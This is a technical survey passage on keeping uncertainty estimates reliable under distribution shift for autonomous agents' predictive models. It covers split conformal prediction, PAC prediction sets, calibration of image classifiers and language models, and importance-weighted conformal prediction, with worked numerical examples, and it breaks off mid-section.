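# Reliable uncertainty estimates under distribution shift: PAC and conformal guarantees for the predictive models of autonomous agents

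## Prediction sets, PAC guarantees and what a change of inputs does to them

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car or a language model that operates software. It acts partly on the predictions of a learned model, which are sometimes wrong. Uncertainty quantification is the field of statistics and machine learning that estimates how often these predictions are wrong, and by how much. Its strongest results are theorems that give guarantees for the output of any model, however accurate, such as "this set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time". These theorems assume nothing about how the model works inside.

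These guarantees assume that the examples engineers use to check the model resemble the inputs that arrive later. Often they don't, because a robot has moved to a new warehouse, winter has come, or a website has changed its layout. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. The checking data come from the source distribution, and the later inputs come from the target distribution.

Researchers have tried five ways to keep uncertainty estimates reliable under distribution shift: improving the model's own estimates, reweighting the old data to resemble the new, enlarging prediction sets to cover a worst case, correcting for errors as they occur, and switching to a fallback when inputs look unfamiliar. Much of this work builds on split conformal prediction and the PAC prediction set, which are both easiest to understand when there is no shift.

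### Calibrated probabilities and prediction sets

Suppose a car's model predicts what a pedestrian at the kerb will do next and outputs only its best guess, such as "stays on the pavement". That guess may be right 95 times in 100, but the planning software gets the same output for a person leaning on a lamp post and for one with a foot in the road. The car should slow down only for the second person, so the planning software also needs the other plausible outcomes.

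One remedy is to attach a probability to every outcome. Probabilities are calibrated if events happen at the stated rates. For example, when the model gives 70% to "crosses", the pedestrian should cross in about 70 of every 100 cases. Deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, stress that this happens even on data from the training distribution, because the network overfits its training examples. The usual fix is temperature scaling. An engineer fits a single number on held-out data, multiplies the logarithms of the network's probabilities by it, and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to one. This changes the network's confidence but not its ranking of the answers. Fitting one number takes little data, but Park and colleagues point out that the adjusted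 probabilities still come with no guarantee.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. If 3% of all pedestrians step into the road, a model that assigns a 3% probability to every pedestrian is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a planner identify which pedestrians are more likely to step out.

A prediction set is a set of possible answers, or an interval, that the system returns in place of a single answer. The guarantee is about how often the set contains the true answer. This probability is called the coverage, and a set that leaves out the true answer is called a miss. A set of every possible answer never misses but gives the planner no information, so the aim is to find the smallest sets that reach the required coverage.

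Probabilities and sets suit different planners. With probabilities, a planner can weigh the drawbacks of braking against the chance of a collision. With a set, it can require that an action be safe under every member. In Park and colleagues' example, the car avoids the pedestrian with high probability by avoiding all the paths in the set. The work on guarantees favours sets because they don't require the model's probabilities to be right. If the probabilities are poor, the methods below produce bigger sets, but the coverage still holds.

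### Split conformal prediction

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the earliest form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the cheap "split" version in 2002. The steps, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give them, are these:

1. Divide the labelled data. Train the model on one part and keep the other, the calibration set of n examples, out of training.
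2. Choose a score, a number that is large when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction badly. For a numerical forecast the distance between forecast and answer will do. For a classifier, take the probability that the model gives to the answer, with a minus sign in front.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
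4. Take as the threshold the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rank is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up to 91. Nine calibration examples have larger scores and stay outside. If the model forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and the 91st smallest forecasting error is 80 centimetres, then the prediction set for every new pedestrian is a disc of 80 centimetres around the forecast point. (A score that divides the error by an estimate of the local noise would give small discs for people who stand still and large ones for people who run. The choice of score decides how useful the sets are, though the guarantee holds for any score.)

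The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1−α if the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with the same probability. The new example's true answer is still unknown, but its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores. It is therefore one of the k smallest with probability k/(n+1), or slightly more if there are ties. This happens exactly when the score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which is the condition for the true answer to enter the set. Since k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the probability is at least 1−α. In the example it is 91/101, or 90.1%.

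Exchangeability is needed only to make every rank equally likely, and the rest of the proof is counting. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the model's accuracy or the shape of the distribution, even when n is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that without ties the coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so large sets are due to the model's errors rather than to excess coverage. But if the ranks are not equally likely, the guarantee no longer holds. If the inputs change so much that every new score is larger than all the calibration scores, the new score always takes the last rank and coverage is zero.

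The usual justification for assuming exchangeability is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Even when that distribution does not change, the scores can stop being exchangeable. If an engineer tries two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one, the calibration examples have influenced the choice of score function and the new example has not, so their scores are no longer exchangeable.

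When α = 0.1, the calibration set needs at least nine examples to be useful. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than n, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible output. With nine, the rank is 9 and the threshold is the largest calibration score.

### One calibration set, used many times

The 90% in the conformal theorem, which statisticians call marginal coverage, is an average over both new inputs and draws of the calibration set. But a developer calibrates a car once, and the car then makes millions of predictions with the same threshold. If the hundred calibration examples happened to be easy, that threshold stays too low, and the overcautious thresholds other developers would get from different draws don't correct it.

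For independent data without ties, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution, the same one as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. For n = 100 examples and rank k = 91, the mean coverage is 90.1%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. There is a 45% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10%, and a 5% chance that it exceeds 15%. More calibration data reduces the spread, but only in proportion to 1/√n.

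*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) measured this on Spambase, a public collection of spam and legitimate emails. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, eight random splits of the data gave miss rates on the test set from 4.1% to 7.7%, with an average of 5.75%. Some of that spread is noise in the test set, and the eight splits overlap, so the figures illustrate the effect but don't measure it precisely.

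A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee deals with the problem by adding a second number, δ. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the miss rate on new data is at most α. "Approximately" refers to α, and "probably" refers to δ, the permitted chance of drawing calibration data for which this bound fails.

The recipe counts misses. For a candidate threshold, count the calibration examples whose true answer falls outside the set. Convert that count into an upper bound on the true miss rate. Then accept the tightest threshold whose bound is at most α. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, express the rule through the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the true miss rate is p, the number of misses among n independent examples follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of k misses or fewer is

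F(k; n, p) = Σ (n choose i) · pⁱ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

This probability falls as the miss rate p rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which it equals δ. Higher values are rejected because they would make so few misses less probable than δ.

For 100 examples and δ = 0.05, four misses give an upper bound of 8.9% on the miss rate, and five give 10.2%, which exceeds α = 0.1. The PAC threshold therefore leaves four examples outside, which makes it the 96th smallest score rather than the 91st used by the conformal method.

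The binomial formula assumes a threshold fixed in advance, but the guarantee still holds when the engineer picks the threshold after seeing the data, because the sets are nested. The chosen threshold is bad only if it is tighter than the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly α. In that case, the looser threshold has no more misses on the calibration set than the chosen one, so at most four. The looser threshold does not depend on the calibration data, so the binomial formula applies to it and gives this event a probability of F(4; 100, 0.1) = 2.4%.

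| 100 calibration examples, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | Split conformal | PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the threshold | 91 | 96 |
| Calibration examples left outside | 9 | 4 |
| Miss rate, averaged over calibration sets | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Chance that the miss rate exceeds 10% | 45% | 2.4% |
| Fewest examples for an informative set | 9 | 29 |

The last row follows from the case of no misses. If the true miss rate were 10%, the probability of no misses in n examples would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 29. For α = 0.01, the two minimums are 99 and 299.

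As the table shows, to be 95% sure that the miss rate is under 10%, the engineer has to accept larger sets, which miss only 5% of the time on average. The PAC threshold here is the same one split conformal prediction would give at α = 0.05. The PAC threshold gets closer to the conformal threshold for α = 0.1 as the amount of data grows. With 1,000 examples, the conformal threshold leaves out 99 and the PAC threshold 84.

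PAC guarantees also need a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove theirs for independent draws from one distribution and warn that exchangeability alone is not enough. Suppose a pool of 1,001 labelled images is shuffled, the first 1,000 are used for calibration and the last is used for testing. Every order is equally likely, so the examples are exchangeable and marginal coverage holds. But the first 1,000 images determine which one is left, so the miss rate for a given calibration set is either 0 or 1. It equals 1 in 8.5% of shuffles (85 of every 1,001), which is more than the permitted 5%. This matters for robots and cars because a thousand consecutive frames from one drive show much the same street and provide far less information than a thousand independent examples.

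### The origins of the bound

The binomial rule is older than machine learning. In 1941, Samuel Wilks asked how large a sample must be for the range between its smallest and largest values to contain a chosen share of the population with a chosen confidence. Covering 90% of the population with 95% confidence takes 46 measurements. If only an upper limit matters, 29 are enough, the same number as in the table. Wilks needed no assumption about the shape of the population's distribution, because the method uses only the rank order of the measurements.

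*Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) provided charts that let engineers look up such limits for samples of up to 500 at three confidence levels. A sample of 100 values divides the number line into 101 blocks, and a limit at the 96th smallest value excludes the top five. The equation behind the 95% chart then shows, with 95% confidence, that the share of the population below the limit is at least just over 91%, which is equivalent to the 8.9% bound on misses.

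The terms "probably" and "approximately" in PAC come from learning theory. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined a class of concepts as learnable if an algorithm can, in a feasible number of steps, find with high probability a program that is wrong on only a small fraction of cases. The paper uses a single parameter for both the probability and the fraction, but notes that two independent ones would be more precise. One illustration is an urn full of marbles of a limited number of types. With more than 99% probability, a modest random sample will include the types of all but 1% of the marbles, but that 1% refers only to the urn from which the sample was drawn.

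In 2012 Vovk connected these lines of work by proving that split conformal prediction, previously known for its marginal guarantee, also has a PAC guarantee. Once the model is trained, Wilks's limits can be applied to the calibration scores as though they were factory measurements. For continuous scores, Vovk's binomial condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so allowing more misses would invalidate the guarantee. "Full" conformal prediction, which uses all the data by retraining the model for every candidate answer, has no such general guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the calibration data produce sets that miss essentially every time. Ordinary scores may behave well, but a general guarantee must also hold for contrived ones like this.

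Park and colleagues brought the method to deep networks in 2020, under the name "confidence sets". They acknowledge that their theorem can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to Vovk's. They add an explicit algorithm, temperature scaling to make the scores more useful, and applications to an image classifier, a visual object tracker and a model of how a simulated running robot moves. They also show why the exact binomial formula is useful. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs only 29 calibration examples before it permits any threshold, compared with about 150 for a simpler inequality in Vovk's paper and more than 1,300 for a textbook bound from learning theory that covers many classes of model at once.

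All of these results assume that the sample is drawn from the same distribution under which the error is measured. Park and colleagues state this assumption in their introduction, where they say that the test data follow the distribution of the training data.

### Covariate shift, label shift and joint shift

The joint distribution of an input x and its true label y can be factored in two ways. One is the probability of each input times the probability of each label given that input. The other is the probability of each label times the probability of each input given that label. The common kinds of shift each leave one of these factors unchanged.

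Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a car that moves from the suburbs to the city centre meets crowded scenes more often, but the label probabilities for any given scene are unchanged. Unlabelled data from the target can help here because they show how the input frequencies have changed. This makes it possible to estimate the importance weights, which are how many times more likely each input is under the target than under the source.

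Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. In Vovk's email experiment, with one threshold for all messages and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.64% of legitimate mail and 9.06% of spam. If 80% of the messages were spam, with spam and legitimate mail otherwise unchanged, the overall miss rate would rise from 5.75% to about 8%. Vovk also tested a separate threshold for each label, which gave miss rates of 5.10% and 5.15%, so a change in the amount of spam would hardly affect the overall rate.

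A joint shift may change anything, including the probability of a label given the input. For example, a software update might make a command delete files that it used to copy. A language-model agent that types the command sends the same text as before, but the outcome is different. Comparing old and new inputs can't reveal this change, because the inputs are the same. A guarantee therefore also needs either a limit on the size or form of the change or some labels from the target distribution.

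Real shifts usually combine several types of shift. A move from day to night changes how often each kind of scene occurs, which is covariate shift, but it may also change how people behave in the same kind of scene, which covariate shift excludes. Each type is defined by assumptions that make a proof possible, and whether a particular shift satisfies them is an empirical question.

### A detector by day and by night

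Suppose a car's detector returns, for each camera image, a set of possible answers for what is in the car's path. Its developer calibrates it on a very large collection of images, 90% taken by day and 10% by night, with a permitted miss rate of 10%. The sets miss the correct answer for 5% of the day images and 55% of the night images, so the average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, exactly the permitted rate.

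Then the operator assigns the car to night deliveries. This is pure covariate shift if a night image of a given scene carries the same label probabilities as before and the night images are of the same kind as before. The sets now miss 55% of the time. If a share r of the driving is at night, the miss rate is 5% plus r times 50 percentage points. That gives 30% if half the driving is at night, and 5% if the car only works by day, in which case its sets are larger than they need to be.

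The PAC version does not protect against this, because its second number, δ, only limits the chance of an unlucky draw of calibration images, and this draw was not unlucky. With ten million more images from the same source, the developer would know the 10% average to several decimal places, but the car would still miss 55% of the time at night. A stricter α lowers the highest possible miss rate at night only in proportion. If the average were 5%, the night images, which make up a tenth of the source, could still have a miss rate of 50%.

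Park and colleagues use nearly the same example in their 2021 paper, a car whose model learns from day and night images but operates at night. They call this a rate shift and note that it can invalidate the prediction sets even if the model still performs well. They distinguish it from a support shift, where the target contains inputs outside the source's range, as would happen in the car's first snowstorm. In experiments on a shifted image collection with a permitted miss rate of 10%, their own uncorrected PAC sets from 2020 exceeded the limit. For example, the set for an image of a sea turtle left out the correct label.

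*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives a bound on how much coverage can vary across inputs when average coverage is at least 1−α, with no further assumptions about the data. For any fraction g, at least a share 1−g of inputs has coverage of 1−α/g or better. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.2, at most a fifth of inputs can have coverage below 50%. With g = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is zero. A detector with an average miss rate of 10% could miss on every night image, if night images are a tenth of the inputs and it never misses by day.

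Colombo also gives a sharper bound that uses the variance of coverage across inputs. For the invented detector that variance is 0.0225, so at most 10% of inputs can have coverage of 45% or less, and the night images make up exactly that 10%. On four public datasets, at α = 0.05, Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015. The estimates average over only a few neighbouring examples, so part of the estimated variance is noise, but they suggest that moderately uneven coverage is common in ordinary benchmarks. These bounds limit only the share of source inputs with poor coverage, and the target may consist entirely of such inputs.

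A developer who anticipated night images could calibrate for them separately, as Vovk did for spam. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions or uselessly large sets, but a guarantee for each of two groups is feasible with enough data from both. If 10 of 100 images were taken at night, they are just enough for an informative conformal set at night, which requires at least 9, but well short of the 29 that a PAC set requires. Separate calibration also depends on someone naming the right groups, and some conditions, such as wet cobblestones under sodium lamps, are harder to name than day and night until a car has trouble with them.

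The developer used only source images for calibration, computing their scores, ranking the scores or counting the misses, and then fixing a threshold. If the operator had planned to use the car only by day, the images, threshold and 10% certificate would have been the same, but the car would have missed 5% of the time instead of 55%. The developer could not have distinguished the two cases from the calibration data.

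## The view that models can report their own uncertainty

The developer had no warning of the night deliveries, but the car's model receives the night images. If its confidence dropped on the images it was likely to get wrong, the planner could slow the car for those images, even if nobody had foreseen the change.

Building uncertainty into the model is attractive because it gives an estimate for each input, whereas coverage is an average over many. It also requires no description of the shift, no sample from the target distribution and no list of groups such as day and night. A good estimate should show more uncertainty far from the training data, where the model has the least evidence. In theory, a model that output the right probability for every input would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, because such a shift leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. Researchers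 disagree about how close real models come to this on unfamiliar inputs.

### Noise in the world and lack of data

Some predictions are uncertain because the world is noisy. Of a hundred pedestrians who stand at the kerb in the same pose, perhaps half will cross, and more training data would not change that. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Other predictions are uncertain because the model was trained on too few relevant examples, as in a self-driving car's first snowstorm. More data would reduce this uncertainty, which is called epistemic.

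Ordinary training deals mainly with the noise. It penalises wrong probabilities on the training examples, so the network learns to output about 50% for the pose at the kerb. The training data contain no snow, so training never penalises wrong probabilities in snow. The network's output there depends on how it extrapolates, and the usual methods make different assumptions about that.

**Softmax confidence** is the default. The network computes a number called a logit for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability is the confidence. With two possible answers, the confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The last layer is usually linear, so doubling every feature's value roughly doubles the difference and raises the confidence, even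 if no training example was near the input.

**Temperature scaling** divides the logits of every input by a single temperature fitted on source data. This works only if the same temperature suits every input. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a logit difference of 4 gives a confidence of 88% instead of 98%. A snow image with the same difference also gets 88%, even if the model is right on only half of such images.

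A **deep ensemble** is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The engineer averages their probabilities. The members tend to agree where the training data constrained them, but elsewhere they may differ. If one gives "crosses" 95% and another gives it 5%, the average of the two is 50%. The disagreement can also serve as a warning. This works only if the members make different mistakes, but they share their training data and usually their design, so they may make the same ones.

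**Bayesian methods** keep a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting, and average the predictions over it. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so engineers approximate it or apply the method only to the last layer. That layer can be a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Functions that fit the training data equally well can differ on inputs far from it, and the layer's uncertainty grows with that difference. How fast it grows depends on the formula the engineer chooses to measure the similarity of two inputs. The layer's inputs are the features that the rest of the network computes, so if snow hardly changes those features, the uncertainty hardly rises on snowy images, even if the training data had none.

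### Expected calibration error

To compare such methods, researchers mostly use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins b.

For example, suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 95% and gets 51 right (85%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 65% and gets 28 right (70%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Across all 100 predictions, mean confidence is 83% and accuracy is 79%. This gap is only 4 points because overconfidence in the 95% bin is partly cancelled by underconfidence in the 65% bin.

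A low ECE on the source can hide poor results at night, just as the detector's average miss rate did. Suppose the car's model is right on 95% of day images and 45% of night images, in the same nine-to-one mix, and always gives a confidence of 90%. Its ECE is zero overall but 0.45 at night. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. A model gets the lowest expected Brier score by predicting the true probability for each input, so it can't do so here by always predicting the average.

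### Image classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) shaped the debate with their benchmark in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on images, text and advertising data, fitted each uncertainty method on unshifted data, and then tested on shifted data. For two standard image collections, they used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each, making 80 distortions in total.

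Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight distortion, but it rose sharply as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks had the best accuracy and, under stronger distortion, the lowest ECE. Model size could not explain the gain, since Ovadia and colleagues found no improvement under medium or strong shift when they doubled the filters in a single network. Running five networks was enough for most of the benefit. The results were worse on inputs with no correct answer, and most methods produced confident predictions when digit classifiers were given images from a different dataset.

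Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under shifts that are more likely in practice than blur or artificial noise. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, with shifts including new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, were the best calibrated. So model builders have made real progress since 2019 on calibration under realistic shifts.

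Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective way to improve a single model's calibration under shift was to add photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures had nothing to do with the task, whether it involved X-rays or animals, but temperature scaling with them did at least as well under shift as a method designed for shifts. This is probably because the textures raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence everywhere. Lower confidence helps where a model is overconfident and hurts where it was already calibrated, and the study did find that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. In ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration under shift as well.

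Most of these methods fail when the input is more heavily damaged. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 unchanged image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. About half of the encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the others on everyday photographs. On four collections of overhead images, both groups had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04 in clear conditions. The team then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity.

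At the third cloud level, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the ECE of the satellite encoders rose to 0.400. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images per collection, changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose encoders. Ensembles helped somewhat at that level but left large calibration errors, and for one satellite encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble slightly increased the error under the heaviest cloud. These ensembles were weaker than those of 2019 because their five members shared one encoder and differed only in the linear classifier. A Gaussian-process layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but in clear conditions its ECE was 0.108, compared with 0.036 for the linear classifier.

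The encoders' features may explain the overconfidence. Under corruption, the satellite encoders' features changed less than the general-purpose ones, and their confidence hardly fell as an image's features moved away from their clear-weather values. If an encoder's output stays almost the same under cloud, it provides little information that any layer on top could use to detect the problem. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because the two groups also differ in architecture and size. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was still the least overconfident of all 16.

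Confidence also failed to identify the bad predictions on heavily corrupted images. On clear images, dropping the least confident tenth of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption increased, and for a few encoders the remaining predictions were slightly less accurate than the full set.

### Language models

A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, from a percentage it states when asked, or from how often repeated attempts give the same answer.

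Further training can make a model's probabilities less reliable. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked image classifiers and the language model Llama3-8B during training or fine-tuning. In each case the ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The standard training loss keeps falling as the model assigns higher probability to the given label, even on ambiguous examples. They saved the early model and penalised the later one for moving away from the early model's predictions, which improved calibration in both image classification and multiple-choice questions. A developer who fine-tunes an agent's model for a small gain in accuracy may therefore make its confidence less useful.

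Agreement between answers is a stronger signal, but it takes a lot of computation if every question needs many attempts. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation and can be calibrated without knowing the correct answers. The method samples two responses to each calibration question and records only whether the final answers match. A small statistical model learns to predict a match from the language model's internal activations, and its predictions are then recalibrated on a second set of questions. In use, the system needs only one response per question.

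They tested nine reasoning models on five tasks, then calibrated on one language or dataset and tested on another. The ECE, averaged over models and shifts, was:

| Source of confidence | New language | New maths dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated percentage | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Predicted agreement (one response) | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
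| Measured agreement (100 responses) | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Predicted agreement beats the other low-compute methods in every column. But it is the only method in the table that depends on calibration data, so only its error can rise when those data don't match. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.046 with matching data. The shift doubled that, leaving it barely better than raw word probabilities. A simpler variant, which recalibrates the word probabilities directly, went from 0.045 to 0.140, which is worse than no calibration. Temperature scaling on images degraded in much the same way.

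The method's theorem guarantees only that the predicted rate of agreement becomes calibrated to the true rate as the number of calibration questions grows. Zollo and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, and that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will still get high confidence.

Most of the evidence on the strongest commercial models concerns the confidence percentages they state, and it is mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by agents. When the evidence was clean, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its average stated confidence in those answers was 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 such answers, with an average stated confidence of 98.4% and an accuracy of 81.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was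 close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident on buried evidence.

Newer models are not reliably better at reporting their uncertainty. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, but was underconfident on every type of question. Two models beat the human tester, but some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models grade other models' output, the verdicts of recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models fit their stated confidence better than those of earlier generations did. This consistency does not show that the verdicts are correct.

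Open research problems are about as far from the training data as a question can get. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give each a probability. The model then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher rating about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the ratings contained some information even on these problems. But a model can rank problems well without being calibrated. If it gave 95% to all its successes and 90% to all its failures, it would rank them perfectly, even though it solved none of the problems it rated at 90%.

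### A robot that compares its own descriptions

Robots can get a similar signal by looking at an object more than once. *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose captioning model labelled a dark shape on a roof as a squirrel. Views from further along the route showed that the shape was a chimney.

*Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) presents UQ-DAAAM, a system that captions each object from three viewpoints. It converts each caption into a unit vector, and captions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The uncertainty score is the logarithm of a determinant that measures the volume the vectors span. For two captions whose vectors have cosine similarity c, the determinant is essentially 1 − c², which is 0.19 when c = 0.9 and 0.75 when c = 0.5. Captions whose words had low probability count for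 more. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system captions the object from up to two more viewpoints and merges the descriptions.

On recordings of outdoor routes, using extra views of the objects flagged as uncertain raised the accuracy of answers to descriptive questions from 71.1% to 76.1%. Using the extra views on random objects instead gave 71.6%, so most of the gain came from selecting objects by their uncertainty score. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, although it grew for the longest routes. The extra views also brought 92.3% of the flagged objects below the uncertainty threshold.

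That last figure measures agreement between captions. The paper's probabilistic guarantee is also about agreement. If clearer views tend to produce captions that fit the existing ones better, then choosing the clearer of two views is at least as likely to lower the score as choosing the other. An extra caption lowers the score only if it overlaps enough with the earlier captions, whether or not they are right. If all three views of a defibrillator produce the caption "fire extinguisher", the score is low and the system may never take another view. Agreement is still informative. When Zhang and colleagues tested the score on three sets of questions about images, correct answers had lower uncertainty than wrong ones in 75% to 85% of pairs.

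### From tested shifts to the next one

Good performance on every shift in a benchmark does not bound a model's calibration error under the next shift. Under a joint shift, the right confidence for the same input can change. Suppose an agent's model is calibrated and 95% confident that a copy command will leave the files safe. If a software update makes the command delete them, the model still outputs 95%, and its calibration error is now 0.95. No confidence that depends only on the input can be right both before and after the update.

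The prospects are better under covariate shift, but an average result over tested shifts still doesn't bound the results under untested ones. Treating the shifts themselves as exchangeable examples would give a bound, but this is hard to justify because researchers choose distortions that they can simulate, and the weather a car meets isn't selected that way. If the 16 types of distortion in the 2019 benchmark and the next one a car meets were equally likely to have come in any order, the chance that the next one is worse than the other 16 would be at most 1 in 17.

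The geospatial results show that an encoder's calibration on one test can be a poor guide to its calibration on another. Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder, had the best calibration of the 16 encoders at the third level of cloud, with an ECE of 0.09. Its ECE was also 0.09 at the third level of motion blur, but there it ranked near the middle, and another encoder reached 0.04. The rank correlation between calibration in clear conditions and calibration under cloud was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on 16 encoders, though the correlation also declined under noise and blur.

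Defenders of better models can accept all this and still argue that every guarantee needs a score, and that better scores give smaller sets. Suppose a model's position forecasts are off by up to 20 centimetres for people who stand still and by up to 2 metres for runners, with all errors in each range equally likely. If 90% of people stand still, a disc with a radius of just under 20 centimetres around each forecast covers 90% of people overall, but only about 10% of runners. A developer who uses one radius for everybody needs 1.8 metres to cover at least 90% of people whatever the share of runners. If the model also outputs the right spread of errors for each person, the developer can use a radius of 18 centimetres for people who stand still and 1.8 metres for runners. These discs cover 90% of people in any mixture, and their average radius in the original mixture is 34 centimetres.

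This reply is strong because a better estimate here both makes the sets smaller and removes the effect of the shift, but it depends on the estimated spread being right in the target distribution. If the model's estimates in snow are half the true spread, the discs are half the size they should be and coverage falls from 90% to 45%. Finding and correcting that error requires information from outside the model, such as images or labels from the snow.

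## The view that a known kind of shift can be corrected by reweighting

Suppose the operator sends the developer unlabelled camera images from the car's first week of night deliveries. Without labels, the developer can't count how often the prediction sets miss, but can see which kinds of scene the car now meets and how often. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that this can be enough to restore the guarantee. If only the frequency of the inputs has changed, a labelled night image from the old collection is as good as a new one. The old collection has too few night images, but the developer can correct for that by giving each one more weight.

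The argument depends on the covariate-shift assumption, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled images. If it holds, the main remaining task is to find the right weights.

### Importance weights

Write p(x) for the frequency of an input x in the source and q(x) for its frequency in the target. The importance weight is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

In the earlier example, 10% of the source images were taken at night. If the car now drives only at night, every night image has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and every day image has a weight of 0. If half the driving is at night, the weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night images and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day images.

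Weights turn source averages into target averages. For any quantity h(x),

Σ p(x) · w(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · h(x),

because p(x) cancels. Take h to be the detector's miss rate, which was 5% by day and 55% at night. For the car that spends half its time driving at night, the weighted source average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 55% = 30%. This is the miss rate that the direct calculation gave earlier, but here every label comes from the source.

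Nobody knows p and q for camera images, so the usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell source images from target images. The only label it needs is where each image came from. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, and the classifier gives an image a probability g of coming from the target, the estimated weight is g/(1 − g). For example, a probability of 80% gives a weight of 4.

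### Weighted conformal prediction

Under covariate shift, the new example's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores, because some of the n+1 examples are more likely than others to be the one drawn from the target distribution. If the car drives mostly at night and only one of the n+1 images is dark, that image is more likely than any other to be the new one.

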